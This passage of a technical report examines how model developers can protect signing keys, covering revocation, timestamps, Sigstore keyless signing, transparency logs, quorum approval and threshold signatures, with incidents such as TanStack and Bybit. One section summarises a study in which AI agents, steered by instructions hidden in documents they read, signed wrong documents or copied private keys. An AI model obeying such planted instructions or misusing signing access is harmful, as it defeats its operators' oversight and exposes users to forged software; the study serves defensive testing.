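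| The owner may find evidence in | The HSM's log | Forgeries that turn up elsewhere | One entry in the HSM's log |

The owner can do everything in the top row of the first column herself. Rejecting a copied key requires the cooperation of everyone who checks signatures. This took a lot of work in 2026, when anyone could work out eight of eMudhra's private keys. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) reports that Chrome found no fraudulent certificates in the public logs, but browsers and other software still had to block the keys. The makers of the Go programming language released two emergency versions that reject the keys, but an existing application gets this protection only after its developer rebuilds it, according to The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security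 Concerns* (2026).

*Patches don't revoke stolen signing keys* (2026), by the security monitoring vendor Suriq, notes that Oracle removed eMudhra's roots from Java on 24 October, but that nobody does this for the keys companies use internally. It cites vCenter, a program for managing virtual machines, whose maker fixed a serious flaw in November 2026. Google and its security firm Mandiant had reported that attackers extracted the key that signs vCenter logins and used it to forge administrators' logins. The fix prevents another theft, but a stolen key keeps working until its owner replaces it.

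A company that signs models for its own systems is in the same position. No browser maker will block its key, so it needs its own list of every system that trusts that key.

On 31 March 2026, an automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library (OpenAI, 2026). The process had access to a certificate and other signing material for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas (The Hacker News, 2026), which an attacker may have stolen. OpenAI thought it unlikely that anyone would distribute a fake application as a result, but it revoked the certificate and asked users to update.

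A verifier cannot assume that an unrevoked certificate is safe. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues collected 43,286 certificates that had been used to sign malware and found that certificate authorities had revoked only 17.56 per cent of them. In 3,789 cases, flaws in the system's design made revocation impossible. These figures include certificates that criminals obtained with false identities as well as stolen ones, so they do not measure how often authorities fail a company that reports a theft.

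### Saving the genuine signatures

Revoking a key outright also invalidates every genuine signature made with it. An owner can avoid this by setting a cut-off date, as Adobe did, but verifiers then need a reliable way to tell when each signature was made. They cannot trust a date that the signing host supplied, because an attacker with root access can set its clock to any time.

A trusted timestamp solves this problem. After the HSM signs, the signing program sends a hash of the signature to an independent timestamp authority. The authority adds the current time, signs both and returns the result, which the developer publishes with the signature. A verifier then knows that the signature existed at that time. DigiCert recommends timestamping every signature because doing so limits the damage when an owner has to revoke a certificate.

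An attacker can also get genuine timestamps, but only for the current time. If the owner sets the cut-off to a time before the intrusion began, and verifiers reject signatures with a later timestamp or none, all the attacker's forgeries fail. This holds whether the attacker copied the key or only misused it on the host.

To choose a safe revocation date, however, the owner must know when the compromise began. Microsoft never established when Storm-0558 obtained its key, so it would have had no safe date to choose. Zhao and colleagues found that 23.78 per cent of revocation dates were inaccurate. A date that is too late leaves the signatures on some malware valid, and they counted 91,346 malicious samples that could still pass the checks on a user's computer. A date that is early enough may also disable genuine software. In the study, 77.78 per cent of the stolen certificates were used to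 sign harmless programs after they had been used to sign malware. The owner has to sign those programs again, as Adobe did.

DigiNotar could not use a cut-off date, because the issuer writes the dates in a certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the intruder might have been able to issue certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, so even a certificate that appeared to be years old could have been a forgery. They concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities.

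Model developers can avoid DigiNotar's difficulty if their signing tool requests timestamps from an outside authority and their users' tools check them. They should set this up before the first release, because a timestamp added after an intrusion cannot prove that a signature is older than the intrusion.

### Logs that the host cannot alter

If the owner has a complete record of what the HSM signed, she may be able to reject only the forgeries. DigiNotar had no such record because its logs were on servers that the intruder controlled, and he had tampered with them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues could treat suspicious entries as clues, but they could not take the absence of such entries as proof that nothing had been forged.

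The HSM's own log was erased whenever the device was switched off. The manufacturer recommended sending the entries to a separate log server, but DigiNotar had not done so, and the log was gone by the time Fox-IT arrived.

Because of these gaps, DigiNotar could not revoke all the certificates it knew about. Revocation requires a certificate's serial number, which the surviving logs did not record, and 198 of the 531 certificates remained without one. Until 1 September, the service that told browsers whether a certificate was valid rejected only certificates on a list of revoked ones. On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar then changed the service to reject every certificate missing from its records.

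A model developer could recover in the same way by publishing a list of her genuine releases and telling users to reject anything else. This is feasible for a company with a few dozen models if the attacker cannot alter the list and users have a trustworthy way to get it.

She can also make the HSM's log more useful in advance. DigiCert advises recording who or what signed, with which key, when and under which policy. If the log includes the hash of each request and goes straight to a machine that the signing host cannot control, she can compare those hashes with the hashes of her releases and look into any signature without a match. If the HSM records only that it used the key, she can still compare totals, and 15 signatures in a month with 12 releases would be reason to investigate.

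## Can short-lived keys and public logs replace a protected key?

A key in SoftHSM or an HSM must stay secret for as long as verifiers trust it, often for more than a year. With Sigstore, the default method in the OMS library, the developer has no long-lived key to protect. The signing program creates a new key pair for each signature and then discards the private key, while a public log records the signature. Sigstore calls this "keyless" signing.

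### One keyless signature, step by step

Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes the procedure, as does PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, from the main registry for Python packages. For a model, it works as follows:

1. The signing program logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub. The provider returns an identity token, a signed statement that names the account. An automated release job gets a token that names the job, so nobody has to type a password.
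2. The program generates a key pair in memory.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity for about ten minutes, and enters the certificate in a public log.
4. The program signs its short statement about the model.
5. It sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which records signatures. Rekor returns a receipt.
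6. The program discards the private key and saves the signature, certificate and receipt in the signature file.

A user may verify the model years after the certificate has expired, so her tool uses the time in Rekor's receipt or a trusted timestamp to check that the certificate was valid when the model was signed. It also checks that the certificate and the signature are in their logs. Sigstore relies on expiry instead of revocation, so in normal use a developer never has to revoke anything.

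The user also has to tell the tool which identity and provider to expect, because a copycat can get valid signatures with his own account.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this method for every training pipeline, with a new certificate for each model. The certificate can name the job that trained the model, which gives the user more information than a company's name does.

### What root access gains

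An attacker with root access can copy the throwaway key from memory, just as he could copy a key from SoftHSM. He has to do it while the key exists, and verifiers should reject anything he signs with it after the certificate expires. But he has little reason to copy it, because he can take the identity token, or have the host request another, and get a certificate for his own key pair. Sigstore removes the lasting key that an attacker could extract, but he can misuse the host's signing identity as easily as he could misuse a key in an HSM.

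How long the misuse can last depends on the login. If the build platform issues tokens only to jobs that run on it, the attacker can get no new tokens once the developer removes him from those jobs. If a person signs from her laptop, the attacker may be able to copy her password and log in elsewhere until she changes it. Sigstore recommends two-factor login for this reason, but it cannot check whether an account uses it.

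Attackers misused a signing identity in this way on 11 May 2026, when they obtained the identity token of a release job at TanStack, which publishes JavaScript libraries. They used it to release 84 malicious files across 42 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build systems, the provenance records had valid Sigstore signatures and named the right repository and release process. Nobody could have told these records from genuine ones. The malicious code later spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI developer Mistral.

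Reinhardt reports in *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem* that the release took less than six minutes. Sigstore certificates last ten minutes, so their expiry made no difference.

Similar attacks followed. *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that on 1 June attackers hijacked a Red Hat release process and published 32 packages with valid provenance. Red Hat said its official products were unaffected. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security firm CloudSEK tied another npm package with valid provenance to the GHAPPIER campaign.

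Signing lets a user's software refuse a file that was swapped on a download site. As these cases show, it protects against a compromised build server only if the attacker can't reach the signing identity, and at TanStack the attacker could. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) makes a popular argument for signing without this condition, saying that signatures seem pointless until either attack happens and then determine whether the user's software refuses the file.

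SLSA Level 3 keeps that identity out of the build's reach. The build platform signs the provenance itself, and code running inside a build can't access the platform's signing secrets or affect other builds. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. According to SLSA, a Level 3 platform would have stopped this attack, but an attacker who controls the code inside a trusted build can still get accurate provenance for a malicious build.

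A model developer can apply the same idea by signing in a separate job that does not load the hundreds of packages used in training. A malicious package in the training job can't request a signature directly, although it can still alter the model before the signing job receives it. The separation doesn't help if the attacker has root access to the machine that runs the signing job.

Short-lived keys do have a clear advantage after an intrusion. *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk*, by the security vendor Aikido, describes stolen build credentials that could let an attacker sign and publish releases as HashiCorp, which makes widely used infrastructure software. Aikido knew of no malicious release, but its advice to users had to cover the whole period until HashiCorp replaced the keys. With Sigstore, an attacker who has lost access to the login should have no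 long-lived key left to sign with.

### What a transparency log adds

DigiNotar's intruder could tamper with its logs because he controlled the servers that held them. A transparency log puts the record out of such an intruder's reach. It is a public list where anyone can see new entries and nobody can delete one unnoticed.

Most such logs use a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, represents the whole list. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in the list, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root. A log of a billion entries has about 30 levels, so the proof needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's list begins with all of yesterday's.

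Sigstore's rules require verifiers to reject a signature that is not in the log, so an attacker who wants users to accept a forgery must first record it publicly. The log accepts the entry because its certificate and signature are valid. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) stresses that a log is useful for exposing unexpected entries rather than blocking them, and that it is much less useful if nobody checks it.

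The owner of an identity has to check the logs, since only the owner knows which releases they made. Sigstore's *Security model* states that Fulcio does not monitor its own certificate log. Trail of Bits, a security company, has improved rekor-monitor, a free tool that developers can run on GitHub to be alerted when a new entry uses their identity. In early 2026 the company was also building a website for the same purpose, according to Sigstore (2026).

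Monitoring has been harder in practice than these plans suggest. The team behind AICR, an NVIDIA software project, wanted to detect any signature under its release identity that did not match a real release. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the first version of Rekor cannot be searched for the kind of identity an automated job uses, so the team would have had to read every entry in the log. It measured its scan at about 50 times slower than the log was growing. Version 2 lets a monitor read entries in bulk, roughly a hundred times faster, so one program can keep up.

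Sigstore had planned to make version 2 the default, but now says the public service will stay with version 1 "for the foreseeable future". It explained on its blog that the change would break some existing software, and that the move to post-quantum algorithms will soon do so again. A developer who uses the default log may therefore find it hard to watch. She could instead search the copy described in *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025), but she would then depend on Google's copy being complete and up to date.

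Even a prompt alert comes after the release. An outside researcher noticed the TanStack releases about 20 minutes after they appeared, far sooner than the seven weeks it took Adobe to learn of its forged signatures, but all 84 files were already public. According to SLSA, both release jobs were marked as failed, so an alarm for packages published by a failed job would have caught the attack within minutes.

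Model developers can check a log more easily than the makers of busy software packages, because a company that releases a dozen models a year can have somebody confirm every entry. Its customers could also wait a day after an entry appears before loading the model, to give the developer time to object. Without such a delay, the log mainly reduces how long a forgery does harm.

### How witnesses stop a log from showing two histories

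A dishonest log operator, or an attacker who controls the log, could keep two versions of the list. They would show users the version with the forged entry and show the developer's monitor the version without it. Each version would pass every mathematical check on its own.

Witnesses are independent parties who prevent this "split view". As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness receives the log's latest root, checks that the new list extends the one it signed before, and adds its own signature. One honest witness can show that the list it sees only grows, but a verifier needs signatures from a quorum to ensure that everybody sees the same list.

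Suppose there are *M* witnesses and a verifier requires *q* signatures. Two conflicting histories need 2*q* signatures between them, so at least 2*q* − *M* witnesses must sign both. With 15 witnesses and a quorum of 10, an attacker would have to corrupt at least five. With a quorum of seven, the attacker might not need to corrupt any, because two separate groups of seven honest witnesses could each see a different history. The quorum therefore has to be more than half of the witnesses.

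The group behind that explanation has placed 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, with custodians around the world. It acknowledges that they share one operator, Google's TrustFabric team, so they are less independent than 15 separately operated witnesses would be. Other operators are joining, but many of their witnesses are still trial versions. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds" of bugs, and IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a testing and a staging witness offered as a courtesy.

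Sigstore enabled witnessing in Rekor version 2 in November 2025, a month after that version was released, but most users remain on version 1. Witnesses protect a user only if the user's verification tool requires their signatures. They also don't read the entries, so they will sign a log that contains forged entries as long as nobody has rewritten it.

### The flaw disclosed in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the software company Chainguard disclosed that an attacker with a single stolen identity token could have made valid Sigstore signatures indefinitely. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, an expired ten-minute certificate could be used to validate signatures on new files. The fault came from the interaction of two features that were each sound alone. Chainguard found it with an AI-based product that it sells, and reported it on 22 November. Sigstore's maintainers fixed their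 Go, Rust and Python software the same day.

Until then, brief access to a token could have been as useful to an attacker as a copied long-lived key. The compromise might have been harder to clean up, since Sigstore relies on expiry and has no routine way to revoke one developer's certificate. The model-signing library uses Sigstore's Python software, so people who verify models should make sure their copy includes the fix. Developers who update only their own machines do not protect users whose old copies still accept such signatures.

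A less serious flaw affected version 2.0.0 of Sigstore's Java software. *CVE-2026-48791*, a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes how an attacker who had taken a temporary key from a user's machine could reuse it later with an old certificate. The software lacked a check against this, and the project's test for that check was faulty. Version 2.1.0 fixed the problem.

Both flaws affected the rule this method depends on, which is that verifiers must reject signatures made after a certificate's end date. If their software gets this wrong, a short-lived key stays usable for as long as any other key.

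### Where the trust has moved

PyPI describes keyless signing as a trade-off in which developers no longer have to look after keys, but users have to trust an outside certificate authority to connect each key with the right identity. Sigstore's threat model describes what an attacker would gain from each party involved.

| What the attacker controls | What he gains | How others can respond |
|---|---|---|
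| The developer's account | Signatures on anything that account may sign | Recover the account through its provider |
| The identity provider | Signatures in the name of any of its users | Find the certificates in the log |
| Fulcio | Certificates in anyone's name | Withdraw trust in Fulcio's key |
| Rekor | The power to make expired certificates look valid, or to deny that genuine signatures exist | Detect changes through monitors and replace the log's key |
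| Sigstore's root keys | The power to pose as Fulcio, Rekor and the certificate log | None, unless Sigstore regains the root keys |

The second row has a precedent in Storm-0558's use of a stolen Microsoft key to sign login tokens. If such a key were stolen from an identity provider that Sigstore accepts, the thief could get certificates in the name of any developer who logs in through that provider. Fulcio has had a related weakness. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-49478* (2026) records that, up to version 1.8.5, a malicious or compromised provider could substitute the keys that Fulcio used to check tokens.

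Keyless signing therefore still depends on protected long-lived keys, but a few specialist organisations hold them instead of every developer. Sigstore points out that someone who stole Fulcio's key would not need to break into Fulcio. Five people from different companies and universities hold the root keys offline, and three of the five must take part in any change to the main keys. They can also mark a key as compromised from a given time, so that genuine earlier signatures stay valid. By contrast, transparency.dev says that the TrustFabric team keeps its trial witnesses' keys encrypted in a cloud secret-storage service.

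*DiVerify* (2024) proposes to reduce reliance on any one provider by requiring several independent proofs of identity before a developer can sign. A prototype built on Sigstore added little delay. The extra proofs would help against an attacker with root access only if enough of them came from outside the compromised host.

### Public releases and private models

Sigstore is a better choice than SoftHSM or a key file for a developer who publishes her models and has no staff to run an HSM. An intruder finds no long-lived key to steal, and any forgery that users accept should appear in a public log. A company that already runs HSMs well gains less from Sigstore, because with an HSM it can control its own key without depending on Google, GitHub or Fulcio, and can sign on a machine with no internet connection.

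Privacy is the strongest reason to avoid the public log. Each entry permanently records a hash, a time and a certificate that names an email address or an automated job. The log does not receive the weights, but competitors could still learn that a company had signed something, how often it does so, and perhaps the name of an unannounced project.

A developer of private models can avoid this in two ways. Cosign, Sigstore's general signing tool, has an option not to upload a signature, according to Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!*. A separate timestamp can still show when she signed, but she loses the public record that would expose a forgery. She can also run her own copies of Fulcio and Rekor, using Sigstore's instructions. Her company then becomes a certificate authority with a long-lived key, which should be kept in an HSM.

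A private log is also easier for an insider to rewrite, since no outsider reads it. In principle, outside witnesses could still sign its root hashes. They need only hashes to check that new entries were added without changing old ones, so the company could keep the entries secret and later prove to a customer or an investigator that it had not removed any.

Logs do not require short-lived keys either. NVIDIA's AICR can sign with a key in a cloud key service and also record the signature in Rekor, so an attacker can't copy the key or erase the record. The OMS library does not yet offer the same protection by default. When a developer signs with a traditional key, the signature file contains only the public key or certificate chain needed to check it, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). A user who verifies that file has no log entry to look for,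 so an attacker who misuses the developer's HSM doesn't need to publish one.

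## Can the signing system refuse a fraudulent request?

A transparency log exposes a fraudulent signature only after the HSM has made it. A developer can also try to prevent the signature by having another machine, or a person, decide whether to sign, but this check has to run somewhere the attacker does not control.

### A signing service on a separate machine

*Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), written by staff of NIST and the US National Security Agency, describes a signing system separate from the machines that build software. A build machine submits a finished file, and the service checks who is submitting it and whether they may do so before having its HSM sign. The paper recommends keeping a list of who may submit code for which projects. It also recommends running very little other software on the machine that holds the keys, keeping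 the service off the production network as far as possible, and having different people administer the service and submit code.

An attacker with root access to the requesting host then has no login to the HSM, so he cannot try its other functions or send it malformed commands like those that defeated the card in Ledger's study. But he can still submit a file in the host's name. Adobe's signing service worked this way and signed malware because the request came from an authorised build server. The CA/Browser Forum allows a host to request signatures unattended, but it requires an authorised individual to give a direct command whenever a root authority signs a certificate.

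The service can refuse more fraudulent requests if it checks the file as well as the sender. The conference talk *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* recommends that a build platform verify a job's output before signing it outside the job. For a model, the service could sign only files whose hashes match those the training platform recorded at the end of an approved job.

An attacker on the release host could not then swap in a model from elsewhere. But if he controls the training platform, he can sabotage the model before the platform records its hash. SLSA cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders altered the build platform to add malicious behaviour to every build. A signing service would have received those files from the expected platform, with matching records.

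### Rules for each key

An attacker cannot raise a daily signature limit from the host if a separate service enforces it. Owners can also give each project its own key, so that an attacker on one team's release host cannot sign another team's models.

Some HSMs enforce such rules themselves. Securosys, which makes HSMs, lets owners specify for each key which operations it allows, when it may be used and who must approve. Securosys says this prevents unauthorised use even if an attacker has taken over the application, but it stops only requests that break a rule. For example, an attacker could still use a key restricted to signing until the end of the year to sign their own model in November. A rule that delays each signature is more useful, if someone learns of the request and can cancel it in time.

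### Quorum approval

Quorum approval requires several people or devices to agree before the HSM uses a key. With a three-of-five rule, an attacker has to deceive or compromise three approvers, and the company can still sign when two are unavailable.

Each approver usually has their own key. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes this process for commands its staff send to the HSMs behind its key service. One operator signs the command and a second adds another signature. The HSM checks both signatures against its stored public keys, then checks that the two signers satisfy the rule for that command. An attacker with root access to a machine that relays the command can block it but cannot supply a missing approval.

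An HSM may offer quorum approval without applying it to signatures. Fortanix sells key-management systems, and its *User's Guide* says that when a group of keys has a quorum policy, a quorum is always required for tasks such as deleting or replacing a key but is optional for signing and other cryptographic operations. Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* describes a hand-held device that connects directly to the HSM, so that administrators never type a password on the host. This keeps the administrators' login from an attacker, but the attacker may still have the signing program's login. AWS says that owners can require a quorum for signing itself in AWS CloudHSM.

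Approvals also need to identify the model being signed. In an older CloudHSM tool for managing users, approvers approve a small file that, as AWS shows it, lists a type of operation, a key number and the name of the officer who asked, but not the change the officer wants to make. If approvals for signing work like this, they permit the use of a key rather than the signing of a particular model, and an attacker on the host can supply his own hash once the approvals arrive. An owner should make sure that each approval includes the model's hash and that the HSM compares it with the hash it is about to sign.

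### Threshold signatures

Quorum approval leaves the whole key in one HSM, whose firmware counts the approvals. An attacker who takes over that firmware can skip the count or copy the key. With a threshold signature, the owner splits the key among several devices so that no device can sign alone.

Free Software Magazine's *Code signing systems* points out that if the holders of a split key put the pieces together whenever they sign, the machine they use has the complete key, and an attacker may still be able to copy it before the machine destroys it. With a threshold signature, the devices sign without ever assembling the key.

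The arithmetic is simplest for Schnorr signatures, the family that includes the widely used Ed25519. Take the same starting point *G* and number *n* as for ECDSA. One device holds a secret number *d*₁ and the other holds *d*₂. The private key is their sum, which neither device knows, and the public key is *Q* = *d*₁*G* + *d*₂*G*. To sign a message:

1. The devices pick fresh random numbers *k*₁ and *k*₂ and exchange *k*₁*G* and *k*₂*G*, which add up to *R*.
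2. Each device computes *e*, the hash of *R*, *Q* and the message.
3. The first device returns *s*₁ = *k*₁ + *ed*₁ (mod *n*), and the second returns *s*₂ = *k*₂ + *ed*₂ (mod *n*).
4. The host adds the two results to get *s*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *s*).

A verifier checks that *sG* = *R* + *eQ*, as it would for a signature from a single device, so users need no new software. Practical schemes add steps that prevent a compromised device from choosing its numbers after receiving the other device's. They can also allow any three of five devices to sign. ECDSA signing is harder to split between devices because its formula divides by the random number.

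If the signing key is split between two devices, an attacker has to break into both to extract it. But the split doesn't make the key harder to misuse if both devices sign automatically, because an attacker with root access to the requesting host can send the same forged message to each. The split prevents misuse only if each device, or the person in charge of it, checks the request independently.

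### Three approvals on one false screen

The signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, did not independently check what they were signing. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole $1.46 billion in ether from a Bybit wallet, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three people had to approve each transfer from the wallet. The thieves did not need to copy the signers' keys, which were in hardware wallets.

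Bybit collected the approvals through a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The thieves broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the page so that it showed the signers a routine transfer while their hardware wallets received a different transaction. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* relays one signer's account that the page had the right address and looked correct, and that he did not check the transaction on his hardware wallet's screen before signing.

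All the signers relied on the same page, so one break-in was enough to deceive them all, and adding more signers who relied on that page would not have helped. CertiK compares the theft with one in October 2024, when attackers who had compromised several developers' devices showed false transaction details and took about $50 million from Radiant Capital.

It is less clear whether the hardware wallets' screens could have prevented the Bybit theft. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped trace the money, told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device. Ledger, which makes the wallets, says that the crucial change was "invisible to the signer". Both accounts could be true, because wallets often show accurate data in a form that only an expert can interpret, according to *Clear Signing*, an Ethereum Foundation announcement (Bruikman,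 2026). An unusually careful signer might have noticed something wrong, but no company should rely on that to protect a billion dollars.

Bybit also had software to detect suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security firm Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems struggle when an attacker gains access through deception, because the transactions can look normal. A signing service that checks for unusual requests would have the same trouble with an altered model submitted on the planned release day.

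Somebody who approves a model release may have even less information than Bybit's signers had, because they may see only a 64-character hash and can't tell by looking whether it is correct. If the approval page runs on the requesting host, an attacker with root access can show the approver the genuine model's name and hash while sending the HSM a different hash. The approver's signature then makes the forgery look more trustworthy.

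### A display the host does not control

The first remedy is a screen that the host cannot alter. According to Ledger's *What Is Clear Signing?*, the chip that stores the keys in a Ledger wallet drives the screen directly. An attacker with root access to the connected computer can change what the wallet receives, but the screen still shows what the wallet is about to sign.

The approver also has to understand what the signing device shows. In May 2026 a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation launched an open standard for readable descriptions of transactions. Bruikman explains that anyone can contribute a description, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet's developers decide which reviewers to trust. The description is separate from the transaction, so its accuracy depends on those reviews. Ledger tells developers that, for one common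 type of message, its device falls back to blind signing if the registry has no matching description.

A similar device for models could receive the whole short statement, compute its hash and show the model's name and version. The name would prove little, because an attacker can give altered weights the same name. The approver would have to compare the file hashes with a list from a source other than the host, such as the team that tested the model. Tired or hurried people make mistakes in this comparison, so it is better to have a machine do it.

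Dfns, which sells wallet technology, reviewed the remedies proposed after the Bybit theft, including readable transactions, split keys and lists of permitted recipients, and concluded that none is enough alone. Dfns has a product to sell, but the conclusion is sound, because a trustworthy screen doesn't help an approver who has nothing to compare it with, and several approvers add little if they all get their information from one place.

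### Devices that demand evidence

Some checks don't need a person. *Exploring transparency apps for the Tillitis TKey* (Möller, 2025) describes two prototypes from the Swedish company Glasklar Teknik. The TKey, a USB security device with an open-source design, runs small programs that can require evidence before they sign.

An attacker with root access can load a program that omits the check, but that program will have a different signing key. When the TKey starts a program, its firmware hashes the program's code together with a secret unique to the device. The program receives only the result and derives its signing key from it. Changing even one instruction therefore produces a different key, which verifiers do not trust.

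The first prototype signs only messages that are already in a transparency log. It works with Sigsum, a simple log system that uses witnesses:

1. The developer signs the message with a separate submission key and sends it to the log.
2. The log returns a proof that includes the witnesses' signatures.
3. The host passes the message and the proof to the TKey.
4. The program checks that an authorised submission key made the entry, that the entry is in the log and that enough witnesses have signed. If so, it signs the message.

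The owner chooses the submission keys and the rule for witnesses. The program uses both to derive its signing key, so an attacker who loosens the rule also gets the wrong key. The owner can also require somebody to touch the device before each signature. An ECDSA signature, including the checks, takes about 15 seconds, a delay that would hardly matter to a company that releases one model a month.

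Möller designed this for systems such as Secure Boot, which checks signatures when a computer starts but can't check a log. It would also suit OMS signatures made with traditional keys, which contain no log entry. If the developer generated her key in such a device, every valid signature should have a log entry, even if users never look for it. An attacker with root access to a host that holds the submission key can log his forgery and have the TKey sign it. But he cannot hide it from anyone who monitors the log unless he also controls the log's key and those of several witnesses.

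The second prototype protects a log's own signing key. It stores the latest version of the log that it signed, and signs a new version only if the log has grown and a proof shows that the old entries are unchanged. Each signature takes about 0.7 seconds. An attacker with root access to the log's server can still add false entries or destroy the key by wiping the device, but cannot get signatures on two conflicting histories. Someone with physical possession of the device might be able to get them by restoring an old copy of its storage, which Möller says the program cannot prevent.

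Both programs were early work. The second needs storage that the TKey lacked in October 2025, though a forthcoming version was to include it. Glasklar Teknik had also not yet built a version of the program for witnesses, which have to sign for many logs quickly. The library that checks the proofs has only 1,374 lines of code, not counting comments or the separate cryptography library it relies on, so outsiders can review it far more easily than a typical HSM's firmware.

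### Registering the hash in advance

A device can't tell whether a model is the right one, but someone can give it the expected hash beforehand. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested this idea on AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which actions to take. An agent may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document it reads. If the agent has access to a key in an HSM, it may then misuse the key even though it can't copy it.

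Two researchers at a Huawei laboratory in Helsinki put several checks between an AI agent and a PKCS#11 token. In their tests, each session lasted at most five minutes and allowed 15 signatures. Before the agent reads any outside content, its operator can register the hash of the document to be signed, and the system then rejects every other document. If the operator has registered nothing, a person must approve the request. A second language model also judges whether the request fits the user's original instructions.

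Sambrook and Sovio ran 12 attack scenarios four times on each of three language models, both with and without the checks, for a total of 144 trials in each condition. The attacks succeeded in 18.1 per cent of trials without the checks and in none with them.

| Attacker's aim | Key storage without the checks | Success without the checks | Success with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature on the wrong document | PKCS#11 token | 22.2% of 72 trials | 0% |
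| An extra signature before the real task | PKCS#11 token | 5.6% of 36 trials | 0% |
| A copy of the private key | Ordinary file | 22.2% of 36 trials | 0% |

The overall figure combines two different comparisons. In the first two rows, the token held the key throughout, and the attacks still produced a fraudulent signature in 18 of 108 trials without the checks. This is direct evidence that moving a key behind PKCS#11 does not prevent misuse. In the third row, the protected system had no readable key file for the agent to find. But the experiments mainly used SoftHSM, which keeps encrypted key files on the host, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of protection against a stronger attacker.

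The firm guarantees came from the registered hashes and from human approval, while the language-model filter was unreliable on its own. A registered hash works by design, since a different document has a different hash. The evidence for human approval is weaker. When the system asked for human approval during the attack tests, nobody answered, and the system treated silence as refusal. In a test with harmless requests, software gave the approval automatically. The study therefore did not measure whether real people would spot a fraudulent request. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that people who receive many requests may start to approve them without looking, and their prototype did not limit how many it sent.

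The study's most important limitation for a compromised signing host is that it excludes attacks on the kernel, the operating system's core program, so its results do not cover an attacker with root access to the machine that runs the checks. Such an attacker could switch off the checks or send requests straight to the token, and with SoftHSM could also copy the key. For the checks to withstand root access on the requesting host, a developer has to run them, and keep the token, on a separate machine.

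The system also worked with a TPM, although the researchers did not repeat the attack trials on it. The TPM took about a third of a second to sign, compared with a thousandth of a second for SoftHSM. When 20 agents used it at once, 67 of 100 requests failed because their sessions expired, mostly while the agents were waiting their turn. An owner who combines strict time limits with slow hardware should test the two together under heavy load.

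Registered hashes suit model releases better than much of an agent's work, because a model's files are final before anyone needs a signature. The team that evaluates a model can compute the hashes on its own machine and register them with the signing service, which then refuses to sign any other files. An attacker with root access to the release host could delay the release, but could not replace the model without also breaking into the evaluators' machine or the signing service, or altering the weights before the evaluators received them.

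## Does hardware storage help if the signature algorithm is weakened?

An HSM keeps the private key away from the host, but the developer publishes the matching public key so that others can check her signatures. This is safe only while nobody can work out the private key from the public one, or make a valid signature without the private key. An attacker who can do either can forge signatures on his own computer, wherever the developer keeps her key. The forgeries won't appear in the HSM's log, and an attestation that the key never left the device will still be true.

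ROCA caused this kind of failure, but only for keys from one manufacturer's chips. In late 2026, researchers and governments raised doubts about the algorithms themselves.

### Forged RSA signatures

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Cryptographers had generally assumed that forging a signature required finding those primes, which is called factoring. In September 2026, Nadia Heninger of the University of California San Diego and her colleagues forged signatures under a 1,024-bit RSA key without factoring its number, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026).

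The method requires temporary access to a device or service that performs RSA operations on data the attacker chooses. Heninger's team used an HSM, according to Antipov's Russian-language news report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026). For a 1,024-bit key, the attacker needs the results of about 4.3 billion such operations. The team's calculations then took 1,380 core-years (the work of one processor core for 1,380 years), spread over five months on a university cluster. OpenNET's *Метод атаки, значительно сокращающий ресурсы для подделки цифровых подписей RSA* (2026) explains that the attacker can then forge a signature on any data, with some further computation each time.

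With a sound signature algorithm, an attacker can misuse a key held in an HSM only while he has access to the host. A weakened algorithm could let him collect the HSM's responses, leave, and decide months later what to forge. He would then have most of what a copied key would give him, even though the private key was still in the HSM.

The number of requests is a serious obstacle, however. An attacker who gets ten signatures a second for ten days collects 8.64 million, or 0.2 per cent of what he needs. At that rate he would need almost 14 years, though a device that answered 1,000 requests a second would give him enough in 50 days. Limiting requests therefore works well against this attack, although it does little against an attacker who wants only one fraudulent signature.

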